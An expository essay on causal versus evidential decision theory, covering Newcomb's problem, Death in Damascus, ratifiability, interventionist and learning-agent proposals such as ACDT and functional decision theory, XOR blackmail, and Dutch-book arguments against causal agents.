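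In the Death in Damascus case, once the man is on the road to Aleppo, he thinks Death is probably waiting there and wishes he had stayed in Damascus. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce, who have developed causal theories of deliberation, both accept that deliberation in such cases may leave the agent with probabilities for the acts rather than a choice of one, and that the agent may regret whatever it then does. Arntzenius, unlike Joyce, thinks the regret counts against the rationality of the act. According to Fusco, Arntzenius holds that decision theory need only tell an agent what to believe about what it will do, not which act to perform. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation ought to settle on an option.

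Where deliberation ends can also depend on the agent's history. In another of Fusco's examples, a near-perfect predictor leaves $10 in Hoboken if she predicts that a woman will go there, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicts that the woman will go to Secaucus. After years of collecting $10 in Hoboken, the woman is 75% confident that she will go there again. Hoboken therefore has a causal expectation of $7.50 and Secaucus one of $3.75, and Skyrms's procedure leads her to Hoboken. If she had begun more than 40% confident that she would go to Secaucus, the procedure would have led her there. Fusco's rule permits either town, whatever her history, because it requires only that an act still look best as its probability approaches 1. Once the woman is nearly in Secaucus, she will be confident that it was the better choice.

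Joyce also would not require the woman to adopt the 75% figure. He holds that a deliberating agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her own acts to her past evidence about them, because her decision is itself new evidence. Isaac Levi went further and denied that agents may assign probabilities to their own acts while deliberating. If Levi is right, the updating in Damascus cannot begin.

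### Tickles and ratifiable decisions

Some philosophers have tried to show that a careful evidential agent would also two-box, so nobody could accuse the causal agent of neglecting evidence. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that the choice and the forecast have a common cause, which in a rational agent is its beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires already has whatever evidence its choice could give it about the box, so the correlation no longer affects its choice, even though it remains in the record. Similarly, in the 2,000 rounds with the hidden coin, an agent that knew its disposition learned nothing more about the box from its act. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, after the inner prompting that the agent notices before it acts.

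The defence fails for agents that don't know themselves well enough. David Lewis and John Pollock pointed out that some agents don't choose on the basis of their beliefs and desires, or don't know what these are. Paul Horwich added that an agent might know them and still not know how they produce its choice. Eells answered with a version in which the agent keeps updating as it deliberates. Simon Huttegger developed this approach further in 2023, but concedes that the two theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* gives a simple case in which the predictor considers both the agent's inclination and whether the agent will act on it. Noticing the inclination is then not enough, just as controlling for disposition was not enough against the predictor that foresaw the coin.

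Richard Jeffrey, an evidential decision theorist, tried to justify two-boxing through ratifiability. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best to the agent under the beliefs it would have after finally deciding on that act. The decision and the act are separate events here, because an agent can decide to take one box and then take both.

Suppose the predictor's forecast correlates with the agent's decision. An agent that has decided to one-box thinks the opaque box is probably full, but it would still gain $1,000 by switching to two-boxing at the last moment. An agent that has decided to two-box thinks the box is probably empty, and it would lose $1,000 by switching. So only the decision to two-box is ratifiable. The agent uses the correlation to infer from its decision what the box probably contains, then keeps that belief fixed while it compares the acts.

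Jeffrey's ratifiability test is very close to what a causal agent does, and Joyce argues that its motivation is causal. Jeffrey conceded in 2004 that ratifiability doesn't bring evidential and causal decision theory into agreement in every case. Paul Weirich and William Harper moved the test into causal decision theory. In their version, the agent compares causal expectations while imagining that it performs the act, rather than merely decides on it.

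### Judging each act by what it would reveal

Andy Egan asked in 2007 why an agent that can foresee what it will believe after an act shouldn't use those better-informed beliefs to evaluate the act. In his example, Mary is thinking of shooting a dictator. A brain lesion makes people murderous and also spoils their aim. Mary thinks she probably doesn't have it, so she expects to hit him if she fires. But if she learned that she had fired, she would conclude that she probably had the lesion and had missed. Egan thinks that she shouldn't shoot and that causal decision theory wrongly tells her to.

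Under Egan's proposal, an agent judges each act by the beliefs it would have after doing that act. In *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco uses a proof from Gibbard and Harper's paper to show that such an agent ends up calculating the evidential expectation. Under the logic that Gibbard and Harper assumed, if the agent does *a*, the claim "if the agent were to do *a*, *s* would result" is true exactly when *s* is true. The claim's probability given *a* is therefore P(s | a), which is the probability used in the evidential expectation. Fusco shows that the same result holds in a version due to Lewis, in which acts fix the chances of outcomes rather than the outcomes themselves.

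Newcomb's problem shows how Egan's rule differs from ratifiability. Egan's rule compares the value of one-boxing to an agent that has learned that it one-boxes, $900,000, with the value of two-boxing to an agent that has learned that it two-boxes, $101,000, so one-boxing comes out ahead by $799,000. The ratifiability test always compares the two options under the same beliefs about the box. A causal agent may therefore learn as much as it likes about what it is going to do, provided that it applies the same beliefs to both options, and this restriction is its partial forgetting.

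According to Fusco, causal decision theorists can reply that Egan's argument repeats an appeal they have already rejected in Newcomb's problem. A causal theory that requires ratifiability doesn't tell Mary to shoot, because shooting stops looking best once she takes into account that she will shoot.

### Is an act an intervention?

An agent that makes the cut treats its decision like a push on the barometer needle rather than an ordinary reading. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that much of the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory is about whether to treat a decision this way. Both sides could use the evidential formula but condition on different events. An evidential agent conditions on taking one box, while a causal agent conditions on an intervention that makes it take one box. Unlike the ordinary act, the intervention is no evidence about the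 contents of the box. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, explains that on this proposal a single rule gives the causal verdict to an agent that sees itself as intervening and the evidential verdict to one that doesn't.

An agent in Newcomb's problem has little reason to see itself as intervening, because the predictor keeps getting its choices right. According to Stern, a two-boxer could reply that only interventions are genuine choices, and that the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should set aside the possibility that it isn't intervening, however likely that is.

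The choice depends heavily on whether the agent ignores the possibility that it is not intervening. Suppose it gives probability *c* to intervening, whichever option it takes, and takes both possibilities into account. The chance of a full box is then 0.8(1 − *c*) higher if it one-boxes than if it two-boxes, so one-boxing has the higher expected value unless *c* is above 0.99875. Christopher Hitchcock proposed in 1996 that the agent should pretend, rather than believe, that its act is free of causal influence. This avoids the false belief, but an evidential decision theorist will ask why a pretence should guide the choice.

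The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects, in the blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, that there may be no intervention for the agent to condition on. Suppose the agent's disposition fully determines its choice, and the predictor errs only because it sometimes misreads that disposition. Then nothing intervenes on the choice, but the agent still has to decide, as robots do. Even when an intervention does occur, it may be irrelevant to deliberation. For example, random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles could make it grab one box. These would technically count as an intervention, but the agent can't control them and shouldn't evaluate one-boxing by imagining that they occur.

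Schwarz also develops an objection that he credits to Stern. An agent gives each of two causal hypotheses a probability of 0.5. Under one, an intervention and a good outcome each have a probability of 0.9, and under the other, each has a probability of 0.1. The intervention and the outcome are independent under both hypotheses. Yet if the agent conditions on the intervention, its confidence in the more favourable hypothesis rises to 0.9, and the probability of the good outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The agent's estimate now reflects a correlation that isn't causal, even though it conditioned on an intervention. This problem is especially likely to affect an agent that learns from a record, because it will seldom be certain of the right causal model.

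In a 2017 paper, Stern proposed evaluating each act under each causal hypothesis and then averaging the results, weighted by the agent's current confidence in each hypothesis. In the example, the good outcome then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 whatever the agent does. Schwarz agrees with the averaging but points out that it makes interventions unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses can be that the box is full and that it is empty. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more under each, so it also pays $1,000 more on average, even if the agent conditions on its ordinary act. Averaging without interventions is essentially the causal decision theory that Lewis and Skyrms had proposed by the early 1980s.

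The defence is stronger in this form because the agent no longer has to imagine a kind of choice that it never makes. It can accept that its disposition determines what it does, like the experimenter who sets the dial to match the air pressure. It still keeps its confidence in each hypothesis fixed across its options, because none of its available acts would change which hypothesis is true. An evidential decision theorist will deny that this reason is good enough, but the disagreement is now about how to choose, and neither side has to believe anything false about where choices come from.

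In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to save the original proposal by adding the condition that, just before a genuine choice, the objective chances must not favour any option. In the example above, both hypotheses would then have to give the intervention the same chance, so conditioning on the intervention would leave the agent's confidence in each hypothesis at 0.5. Stern finds this view attractive but doesn't claim to have established it. The condition is demanding, since of the 2,000 rounds with the hidden coin, only the 200 that the coin decided would clearly meet it.

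Evidence about the outcome causes further trouble. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern imagines a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better if their mothers smoked, because smoking then explains the low weight, which might otherwise be due to a genetic condition. Even an intervention to smoke would be good news about the baby's genes, though it wouldn't improve them. Stern proposes a new rule for updating on such evidence.

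### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers also object that they usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, and ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so smart. Lewis replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. By the time they chose, there was no million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

The record of 200 rounds illustrates the reply. In the 100 rounds where the agent one-boxed, it took a total of $90 million from the opaque boxes and left $100,000 in the clear boxes. In the 100 rounds where it two-boxed, it took $10 million from the opaque boxes and $100,000 from the clear ones. Gallow (2021), in *Riches and Rationality*, has a fictional two-boxer conclude that the mark of rationality is long-run wealth creation rather than long-run wealth. If a choice creates only what it adds to the money already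 in the opaque box, two-boxing creates $1,000 a round and one-boxing creates nothing.

Lewis did not think his reply should convince a one-boxer. He asked whether one-boxers must at least admit that a predictor could enrich irrational people, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagined a predictor who leaves a million only for people he expects to choose irrationally by the evidential standard. If one-boxing is irrational by that standard, the predictor rewards predicted one-boxers, so one-boxing is excellent evidence of a million and therefore rational. If two-boxing is irrational, the same reasoning makes it rational. If the two options tie, neither is irrational and the predictor never leaves a million, but then two-boxing is better by $1,000, so they don't tie.

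No such predictor is possible, so an evidential agent can't expect to be poorer for choosing rationally by its own standard, whereas a causal agent in Newcomb's problem does expect this. Lewis concluded that the exchange was a standoff, since one-boxers can consistently hold that their riches prove one-boxing is rational, and two-boxers can consistently deny it. Adam Bales's *Richness and rationality* similarly argues that the objection that two-boxers end up poorer doesn't resolve the debate about causal decision theory.

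A causal agent can still benefit from learning that one-boxers get rich, if it can change its disposition before the forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a causal decision theorist may consider this preparation rational and still consider one-boxing itself irrational. In the next round, such an agent would take one box, probably find the million, and judge that it should also have taken the $1,000 in the other box.

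## Philosophical arguments that the causal model is wrong

The defence of the causal agent assumes that the agent's causal graph is correct. On this defence, no arrow runs from the choice to the box because the predictor closed the box before the agent chose, and the only open question is how to treat the remaining correlation. Other philosophers and decision theorists question the graph itself. They ask how the agent can be so sure that the arrow is missing if the box is full nine out of ten times that the agent one-boxes, whatever prompts it to do so.

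Suppose the predictor foresees the coin toss that decides the agent's choice. After the cut, the agent uses a probability of 0.5 for a full box under either act. At that probability, about 50 boxes would be full in 100 rounds where the coin selects one-boxing, but the agent finds 90. A defender will answer that the 0.5 is only for comparing options, not for forecasting. The critics reply that an agent shouldn't compare its options using a probability that turns out wrong whichever option it takes. They think the agent's earlier mistake was choosing a graph without consulting its record.

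### An agent that learns its own arrows

An agent design called ACDT, short for "(a)causal decision theory", is meant to correct this while staying as close as possible to causal decision theory. The agent first deletes every arrow into its choice, as any causal agent does, but keeps whatever it learned through those arrows. It then adds candidate arrows from its choice to all the other variables, including those that took their values before it chose. Each combination of these arrows makes a different graph, and the agent keeps the graph that best predicts its record. It then takes the act with the highest causal expectation in that graph.

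In Newcomb's problem, the arrow that the causal model may be missing runs from the choice to the forecast. Suppose a coin has decided the agent's choices and the predictor foresaw the tosses. Without the arrow, the graph gives a full box a probability of 0.5 after either act. With it, the probability is 0.9 after one-boxing and 0.1 after two-boxing. Each round in which the contents match the act multiplies the odds in favour of the arrow by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Nine matches in ten rounds multiply the odds by about 40. At that rate, an agent that started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the arrow would narrowly favour it after 20 rounds and favour it by about 60 to 1 after 30. Once its model includes the arrow, the agent one-boxes, as any causal agent does when the other player waits for its announcement.

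The result is different if the predictor reads only the agent's disposition, as in the 2,000 rounds with the hidden coin. An agent that has logged its dispositions gains no accuracy from the extra arrow, so it should keep the usual graph and take both boxes. If it hasn't logged them and pools its rounds, it will probably add the arrow and one-box. So ACDT doesn't guarantee one-boxing, because what the agent learns depends on the predictor and on what the record contains.

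The same steps work in a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy. If the two have always acted alike, the record supports an arrow from the agent's choice to the copy's. With the prison terms used earlier, the agent then expects one year for silence and five for confession, so it stays silent. It needs no concept of being identical to anyone, but it does need a record with both joint silences and joint confessions, which may be hard to get. If each prisoner explores by tossing its own coin, the two will often act differently in those rounds, and the evidence for the arrow weakens. Similarly, the logical-inductor agents learned to defect because their imitator could not predict their exploration.

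An ACDT agent that has only watched other people play must first learn that their results are evidence about its own causal graph. Some links will never show up in any record. For example, if the million goes to a charity and the agent never hears whether it arrived, the agent can't learn from any number of rounds whether its choice correlates with the donation. A designer could speed up the learning by making the agent readier to add the arrow to its graph whenever it sees good evidence of an accurate predictor. Part of the agent's conclusion would then come from the designer rather than from its record.

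A similar argument applies to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no computer could run in full. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the acts with the highest expected reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's act as input and output what the agent then observes. A very short program that outputs a full box after one-boxing and an empty box after two-boxing fits a reliable predictor's record well. AIXI should therefore come to one-box in repeated play, provided it has tried both acts. This is an informal argument rather than a theorem. AIXI resembles a causal agent because it treats its acts as inputs from outside the environment, but the "causes" it learns this way need not be physical causes. An agent that already knew some physics might be slower to accept the short program, since it could spend many rounds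 looking for a hidden mechanism that links its act to the box's contents.

### What the arrow could stand for

ACDT does not specify what the extra arrow represents. A causal decision theorist will want to know, because the forecast is made before the choice and the standard description of the problem rules out backward causation.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare the agent and its predictor to two pocket calculators. If one working calculator shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, another will show the same, although neither affects the other. An accurate predictor has a model of the agent, and both the model and the agent compute the output of the agent's decision procedure. Functional decision theory therefore treats that output as what the agent chooses. In the graph, arrows run from the output to both the act and the forecast. When the agent imagines taking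 one box, it also imagines that the predictor foresaw this, so it one-boxes even in its first round, without any record.

One objection to causal decision theory is that it relies on impossible interventions. Suppose the predictor is perfect, and a causal agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. Asked what would have happened if it had taken only the opaque box, the agent answers that it would have left with nothing. But that could happen only if the perfect predictor had predicted this choice wrongly.

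Yudkowsky and Soares think this leads to a serious mistake in the story of Death in Damascus. Suppose Death's forecasts are perfect, even when the man tosses an ordinary coin, and the man values survival at $1,000,000. Someone offers him, for $1, a coin that Death cannot predict, which would raise his chance of survival from zero to 50%. But at the balance point his causal calculation already gives him a 50% chance, so the coin appears to add nothing and he declines it, although he knows it would help.

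The charge of impossibility applies to functional decision theory too. A procedure has only one output for a given input, so an agent that imagines a different output is imagining something that can't happen. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and reply that a causal agent in a deterministic world faces the same problem when it imagines an act it won't perform. Impossibility alone then can't decide between the theories, so their argument for functional decision theory depends on which imagined worlds lead agents to good results. The theory also gives little help to an agent that starts with only a record, because its formal definition assumes the agent is given a graph with the arrows from its decision procedure already drawn. The agent would still have to find out whether a particular predictor models it or only uses the agent's age.

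Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, uses ordinary causal arrows to argue that causal decision theorists should one-box, though he had been a committed two-boxer since 1976. His argument separates the decision from the act that carries it out, and he develops it with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. In the puzzle, a scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scan at midnight determines whether you get the money, and you don't have to drink the toxin to keep it. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this now, it seems that you can't form the intention.

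Spohn's solution is to decide before midnight to drink and not reopen the question. That one decision causes both the favourable scan and the drinking, and the two together are worth having. If we leave the decision out of the graph, we need an arrow from the drinking back to the earlier scan to represent their correlation. Spohn calls this a "shadow arrow". It stands for the omitted common cause, not for backward causation. Likewise, in Newcomb's problem, he takes the decision to one-box to cause both the forecast and the act.

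The position of the common cause matters. Eells had placed it earlier in the causal chain, before the decision, and Spohn accepts his argument that an agent should then take both boxes. Spohn illustrates the difference with smoking. If a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, a person with the desire may as well smoke. But if the desire itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, a rational person would be better off without the desire and so wouldn't smoke.

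People in Newcomb's problem seem to make up their minds in front of the boxes, which is a difficulty for Spohn's account. He suggests that a rational agent was committed to one-boxing all along and merely discovers this when it deliberates. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account, and the weakness is serious. Causal decision theorists already agree that an agent benefits from committing to one-boxing before the prediction. They disagree with one-boxers about an agent that is still free to decide after the box has closed, and Spohn's graph for one-boxing does not describe that agent. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* replies to Spohn by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model, and also arrives at one-boxing.

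Price would count the arrow as causal without any hidden common cause. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) proposes that an outcome causally depends on an act if an expert, judging from the position of someone deciding whether to do the act, would give the outcome a different probability given the act. On this definition, the contents of the box depend causally on the choice whenever the choice is evidence about them from the agent's standpoint.

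Price motivates the proposal with a bet on a fair coin. You win $100 if you bet on heads and it lands heads, and $50 if you bet on tails and it lands tails, so heads looks better. Then a reliable source with knowledge of the future tells you that when you bet, the coin lands tails 99% of the time. Betting on heads is now worth $1 on average, and betting on tails $49.50. Lewis held that such foreknowledge should override what you know about the chances, but in Newcomb's problem he would not let the evidence override his beliefs about causes. Price finds these two positions hard to combine, and would follow the evidence in both cases. He allows that people may reserve the word "cause" for physical influence, but thinks they should then accept that Newcomb's problem is an exception to causal decision theory.

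Price's definition can look like a change of vocabulary, which can't make a bad choice good. Price anticipates this objection and answers that two-boxers must explain why physical causation should guide choice when the evidence points the other way. He takes Lewis's description of the debate as a standoff as a sign that they have no explanation. But a standoff doesn't show that one-boxers are right either. Price's definition does make sense of ACDT's arrow, as a statement of what the agent should expect when it acts.

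### If the past determines the choice

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment keeps more of causal decision theory than Price does. He begins with an example by Arif Ahmed in which you can raise your arm or keep it down, and your payoff depends on whether yesterday's state of the world and the laws of nature together determine that you keep it down.

| | The past determines that the arm stays down | The past does not determine this |
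|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

You have no influence over the past or the laws, and raising your arm pays $9 more in each column, so you should raise it according to the usual versions of causal decision theory. But suppose you are certain that the past determines everything you do. If you raise your arm, the past can't have determined that it would stay down, so you are certain to lose $1. If you keep it down, you are certain to win $1.

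Kment agrees with the causal theorist that you should hold fixed whatever your decision doesn't affect. He adds that you should evaluate an act only across the possible pasts and laws that are compatible with it. A past that determines that your arm stays down is incompatible with raising it, so the calculation excludes the $10 prize.

The result is a hybrid of evidential and causal decision theory. An agent should use the evidential expectation if it is certain that facts beyond its influence determine its act, and the causal expectation if it is certain that they don't. If it is unsure, it should average the two, weighting them by the probability that such facts determine its act, given that they allow the option being evaluated.

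In Newcomb's problem, even a small probability that the past determines the agent's choice is enough to favor one-boxing. Suppose that if the past does determine the choice, the predictor is right 90% of the time. If it doesn't, the opaque box is full half the time, whatever the agent does. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or two, one-boxing has the higher expected value once the agent gives determinism a probability above about 0.25%. At a probability of 50%, one-boxing is worth about $633,000 and two-boxing about $368,000.

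The proposal requires Kment to restrict the principle that an option is better if it pays more in every state the agent can't influence. It also makes the agent's choice depend on whether it believes the past determines its choices, which it can't learn from its record. A 90% match between choices and forecasts could arise because the past determined every choice and the predictor sometimes misread it, or because the past only made each choice highly likely. Two agents with the same 200 rounds and the same payoffs could therefore choose differently because only one of them believes in determinism.

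### Learning too much: smoking and termites

An agent that is willing to add arrows may add too many. The standard test is the smoking lesion, which is similar to Spohn's smoking gene. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of fatal lung cancer, compared with 1% for people without it. Smoking itself is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, while escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. The agent can't tell whether it has the lesion.

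Suppose half the population has the lesion, and that nine in ten of those people smoke, compared with one in ten of the rest. About 89% of smokers then get cancer, and about 11% of non-smokers. An ACDT agent that learns from a record of these people's habits that omits the lesion will find that an arrow from smoking to cancer predicts very well. It will then give up smoking, even though this doesn't lower its risk of cancer. If smoking had been assigned at random, the cancer rate would have been 50% in both groups and the agent would have dropped the arrow. The agent can hardly run that experiment on itself, because the disease is fatal, so it has to rely on other people's results and know that they apply to its own case.

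Anyone who recommends one-boxing has to explain why an agent shouldn't also give up smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that, before the forecast, a causal agent would sign a contract binding it to take one box, since this would change the forecast, but would refuse a contract binding it not to smoke, since this wouldn't affect the lesion. They still advise philosophers to drop the smoking example, because it requires an agent that is unsure of its own desires. The correlation between smoking and the lesion is also suspect, because it would disappear if everyone followed evidential decision theory and refrained from smoking.

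XOR blackmail, a problem due to Soares and Benja Fallenstein, avoids these complications. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. The letter explains this rule. Once she has the letter, she knows that she has termites if and only if she refuses to pay, so an evidential agent pays. But paying has no effect on whether she has termites. If one house in a hundred has them, the averages are as follows.

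| Policy on receiving a letter | How often a letter comes | Loss when it comes | Average loss over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 99% | $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | 1% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

A homeowner who pays is $990 worse off on average. Her policy affects how often she gets the letter but not how often she gets termites. A causal agent refuses to pay because the house either already has termites or doesn't. A functional agent also refuses, because a different output from its decision procedure would change whether the letter came but not whether the house had termites.

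What an ACDT agent learns to do depends on which rounds it logs. If it logs only the rounds in which a letter came, a model with an arrow from paying to termites predicts perfectly, so the agent pays. If it logs every round, it will see about 10 infestations in 1,000 rounds under either policy, but about 990 letters if its policy is to pay and 10 if its policy is to refuse. An arrow from the policy to the letter then makes the model much more accurate, while an arrow to the termites adds no accuracy, so the agent learns to refuse. An ordinary causal agent refuses the first time, but ACDT needs many rounds to learn to do so because termites are rare and a homeowner who refuses hardly ever gets a letter.

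In XOR blackmail, the homeowner makes a choice only when a letter has come, so in the other rounds there is no act for an arrow to start from. The agent therefore has to attach its candidate arrows to its policy, meaning what it would do if a letter came. A more cautious version of ACDT would add arrows only to the variables that originally had arrows into the choice. These include the letter but not the termites, so the agent would never pay. But this safeguard works only if the agent already has the right graph, an assumption ACDT was supposed to avoid.

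### Predicting and manipulating

The general reply from causal decision theorists is that a graph can predict well and still be no guide to action. An agent whose graph had an arrow from the barometer needle to the weather would forecast storms successfully until somebody pushed the needle. ACDT selects graphs by how well they predict, but a causal arrow is supposed to represent what an intervention would do.

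In a passage that Price quotes, Joyce argues that someone who takes one box and finds the million must believe she would have got it whatever she did, so leaving the other box cost her $1,000. Price's one-boxer believes instead that if she had taken both boxes, she would have found only $1,000. She and Joyce expect the same boxes to be full, and they disagree only about what she would have found if she had taken both.

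Experiments can narrow the disagreement. Price suggests asking whether one-boxers would still end up richer if each agent's decision policy were assigned at random. We can add a second test, in which the agent keeps its policy but its act is determined by something the predictor can't read, such as radioactive decay after the box has closed. Together, the tests distinguish a player who waits for the agent's announcement from a predictor who reads its policy, and both from the smoking lesion.

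| | Chance assigns the policy before the forecast | An unreadable source decides the act afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Other player waits for the announcement | Link remains | Link remains |
| Predictor reads the policy | Link remains | Link disappears |
| Smoking lesion | Link disappears | Link disappears |

In the smoking case, the "forecast" is the lesion, which is there from the start. If the link disappears under both tests, the extra arrow is a mistake and the agent should smoke. If it remains under both, the act itself appears to make a difference, and even a causal agent should follow the correlation. The middle row describes the usual Newcomb predictor, where the arrow should start at the policy. An ACDT agent that draws it from the act has misplaced it.

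A causal decision theorist will read the middle row as a reason to change one's policy in advance, but not to one-box afterwards. A one-boxer will answer that the agent's ordinary choices come from its policy, which the predictor has read, and not from radioactive decay. An agent also can't always run the second test. If the predictor foresees every source of randomness the agent can use, the link will survive each attempt to break it, and Joyce and Price will continue to expect the same contents in every box the agent opens.

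## Whether bets can exploit the agent

Joyce and Price expect the same contents in every box, so neither could win money from the other by betting on them. A causal agent may be more vulnerable, because it takes the correlation into account when betting but ignores it when comparing its options. A trader who deals with the agent both when it bets and when it chooses might be able to buy at one price and sell at the other.

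Lewis's reply to one-boxers would not cover losses of this kind. In Newcomb's problem, the causal agent usually finds less money than one-boxers do, but it never gives up money it already has. An agent that loses to a trader could have kept its money by refusing the bet.

### Losing to a good guesser

Suppose an agent can say "zero" or "one", or leave with nothing. A near-perfect predictor forecasts which word it will say. If the forecast is wrong, the agent gains 3 units of utility and the game ends. If the forecast is right, the agent loses 1 and the game starts again.

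Let *p* be the agent's probability that the forecast is "zero". The causal expected payoff is 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1 for saying "one" and 3 − 4*p* for saying "zero". These always add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more, while leaving is worth 0. The causal agent therefore plays, loses, repeats the calculation and plays again. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent loses an average of 99 rounds before winning one and finishes an average of 96 units down. An evidential agent that has learned the predictor's accuracy expects to lose 0.96 units per round, so it leaves.

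The causal agent can notice its losses and work out the predictor's hit rate. It would even bet a spectator that it is about to lose again. But its causal expectations depend only on *p*, the probability that the forecast is "zero", and not on the hit rate. If the agent has said each word about half the time, the predictor has also forecast each word about half the time. The record then supports a *p* of 0.5, at which either word seems to be worth 1.

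Longer deliberation doesn't help. Like the man in Damascus, the agent may settle at even odds between the two words. At those odds, saying either word still looks better than leaving, and tossing a coin whose result the predictor couldn't foresee seems to add nothing.

Even an accurate causal model may not protect the agent from these bets. The forecast and the word both come from the agent's way of thinking, and its model may already include this common cause. But its decision rule cuts the link between its thinking and its word before it compares its options. An ACDT agent would escape by adding to its causal model an arrow from the word to the forecast.

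### Forecasts the agent could correct

Another game puts the complaint in a more general form. In abramdemski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, the agent plays matching pennies against an opponent who sees its move first. Whichever side of the coin the agent picks, it gets 0, and it would have got 1 from the other side. The agent keeps choosing the side that it least expects to choose, and its causal expectation for each side approaches 1/2. If it may also sit out for a payment of 1/4, it keeps playing for a half that it never receives. (The post writes "EDT" at this point, but the argument needs the causal agent, since an evidential agent that understands the game expects 0 and sits out.)

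An arrow runs from the agent's choice to the opponent's, as in the open version of Newcomb's problem, so a causal agent with the right graph would also expect 0. The example works only because it assumes a way of evaluating acts that omits this arrow, so abramdemski blames the bad result on the agent's counterfactuals, though others might call the game unfair. But if the opponent predicted the move perfectly instead of seeing it, the payoffs would be the same, and there would be no such arrow to add to the causal agent's graph.

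abramdemski proposes that a learning agent's counterfactual forecasts should not be systematically correctable. The idea resembles the standard for logical inductors, which no efficient trading strategy can exploit. If the agent meets similar situations again and again, what it expects from the act it takes should not keep differing from what it gets. In matching pennies, anyone could improve the agent's forecasts by replacing every 1/2 with 0.

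The causal agent in the guessing game breaks this rule, as does the man in Damascus if Death foresees his coin tosses, because the results of their choices keep surprising them. The settled two-boxer in Newcomb's problem obeys it because two-boxing pays what it expects. The agent never one-boxes, so it never tests its low estimate of what one-boxing would pay. abramdemski concedes that the principle doesn't rule out this agent, because the argument covers only acts that the agent continues to take.

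### Buying a bet and selling it back

abramdemski suspected that a bookmaker could turn correctable forecasts into a Dutch book by having the agent place one bet as part of its choice and another at a different time. A fuller version of the argument, from 2020, has the agent buy a bet just before it chooses and sell it back while choosing.

If the agent faces the predictor with 90% accuracy and thinks it has a 1% chance of one-boxing, it puts the chance of a full box at 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.108. One-boxing then has a causal expectation of $108,000 and an evidential expectation of $900,000. The bookmaker offers a contract that is void if the agent two-boxes. If the agent one-boxes, it receives its winnings from the box minus $108,000, so it receives $892,000 if the box is full and pays $108,000 if the box is empty.

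Before choosing, the agent values the contract like any other bet on an uncertain event. There is a 1% chance that it will one-box, and in that case it expects the contract to bring $900,000 − $108,000 = $792,000. The contract is therefore worth $7,920, so the agent buys it for $200.

While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for $100. Selling is now part of the act, so the agent uses its causal expectations. If it two-boxes, the contract is worth nothing because it is void. If it one-boxes, the contract is worth 0.108 × $892,000 − 0.892 × $108,000, which is also nothing. The agent now has four options, with these causal expectations (leaving out the $200 that it has already spent):

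| Option | Keep the contract | Sell the contract |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $108,000 | $108,100 |
| Two-box | $109,000 | $109,100 |

Selling looks better by $100 whichever boxes the agent takes. After selling, the agent has paid $200, recovered $100, and given up the contract.

The same construction works for any act *a* with a positive probability whose two expectations differ. If the evidential expectation is higher, the contract pays U − E(U|do(a)) when the agent does *a*. Its value beforehand is

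P(a) · [E(U|a) − E(U|do(a))]

and its causal value during the choice is zero. If the causal expectation is higher, the bookmaker reverses the payments. He needs to know only the agent's two expectations and the probability it gives the act, all of which the agent knows too. He doesn't need to know what it will choose.

The Dutch book works because the agent buys at a price that reflects the correlation and sells at a price that doesn't.

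### Where the one per cent comes from

This bookmaker cannot exploit a causal agent that is certain it will two-box. Beforehand, the contract on one-boxing is worthless to the agent because it is sure the contract will be void. Its evidential expectation for one-boxing is undefined because it gives one-boxing a probability of zero. For two-boxing, the act it does take, its causal and evidential expectations are both $101,000.

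The bookmaker could try to run the scheme in reverse, paying the agent to accept an unfavourable contract on one-boxing and charging it to cancel the contract later. But an agent that two-boxes lets the contract lapse and keeps the payment. The bookmaker can show only that the agent would rather one-box and pay to cancel the contract than one-box and keep it. That preference is odd, but it costs the agent nothing as long as it never one-boxes.

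For the standard predictor, the contract's value beforehand is $800,000 × *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability of one-boxing. The value is $7,920 when *q* is 1% and about $80 when *q* is 0.01%. An agent that learns from its record that it always two-boxes can therefore shrink its possible losses towards zero without revising its view of what one-boxing would bring.

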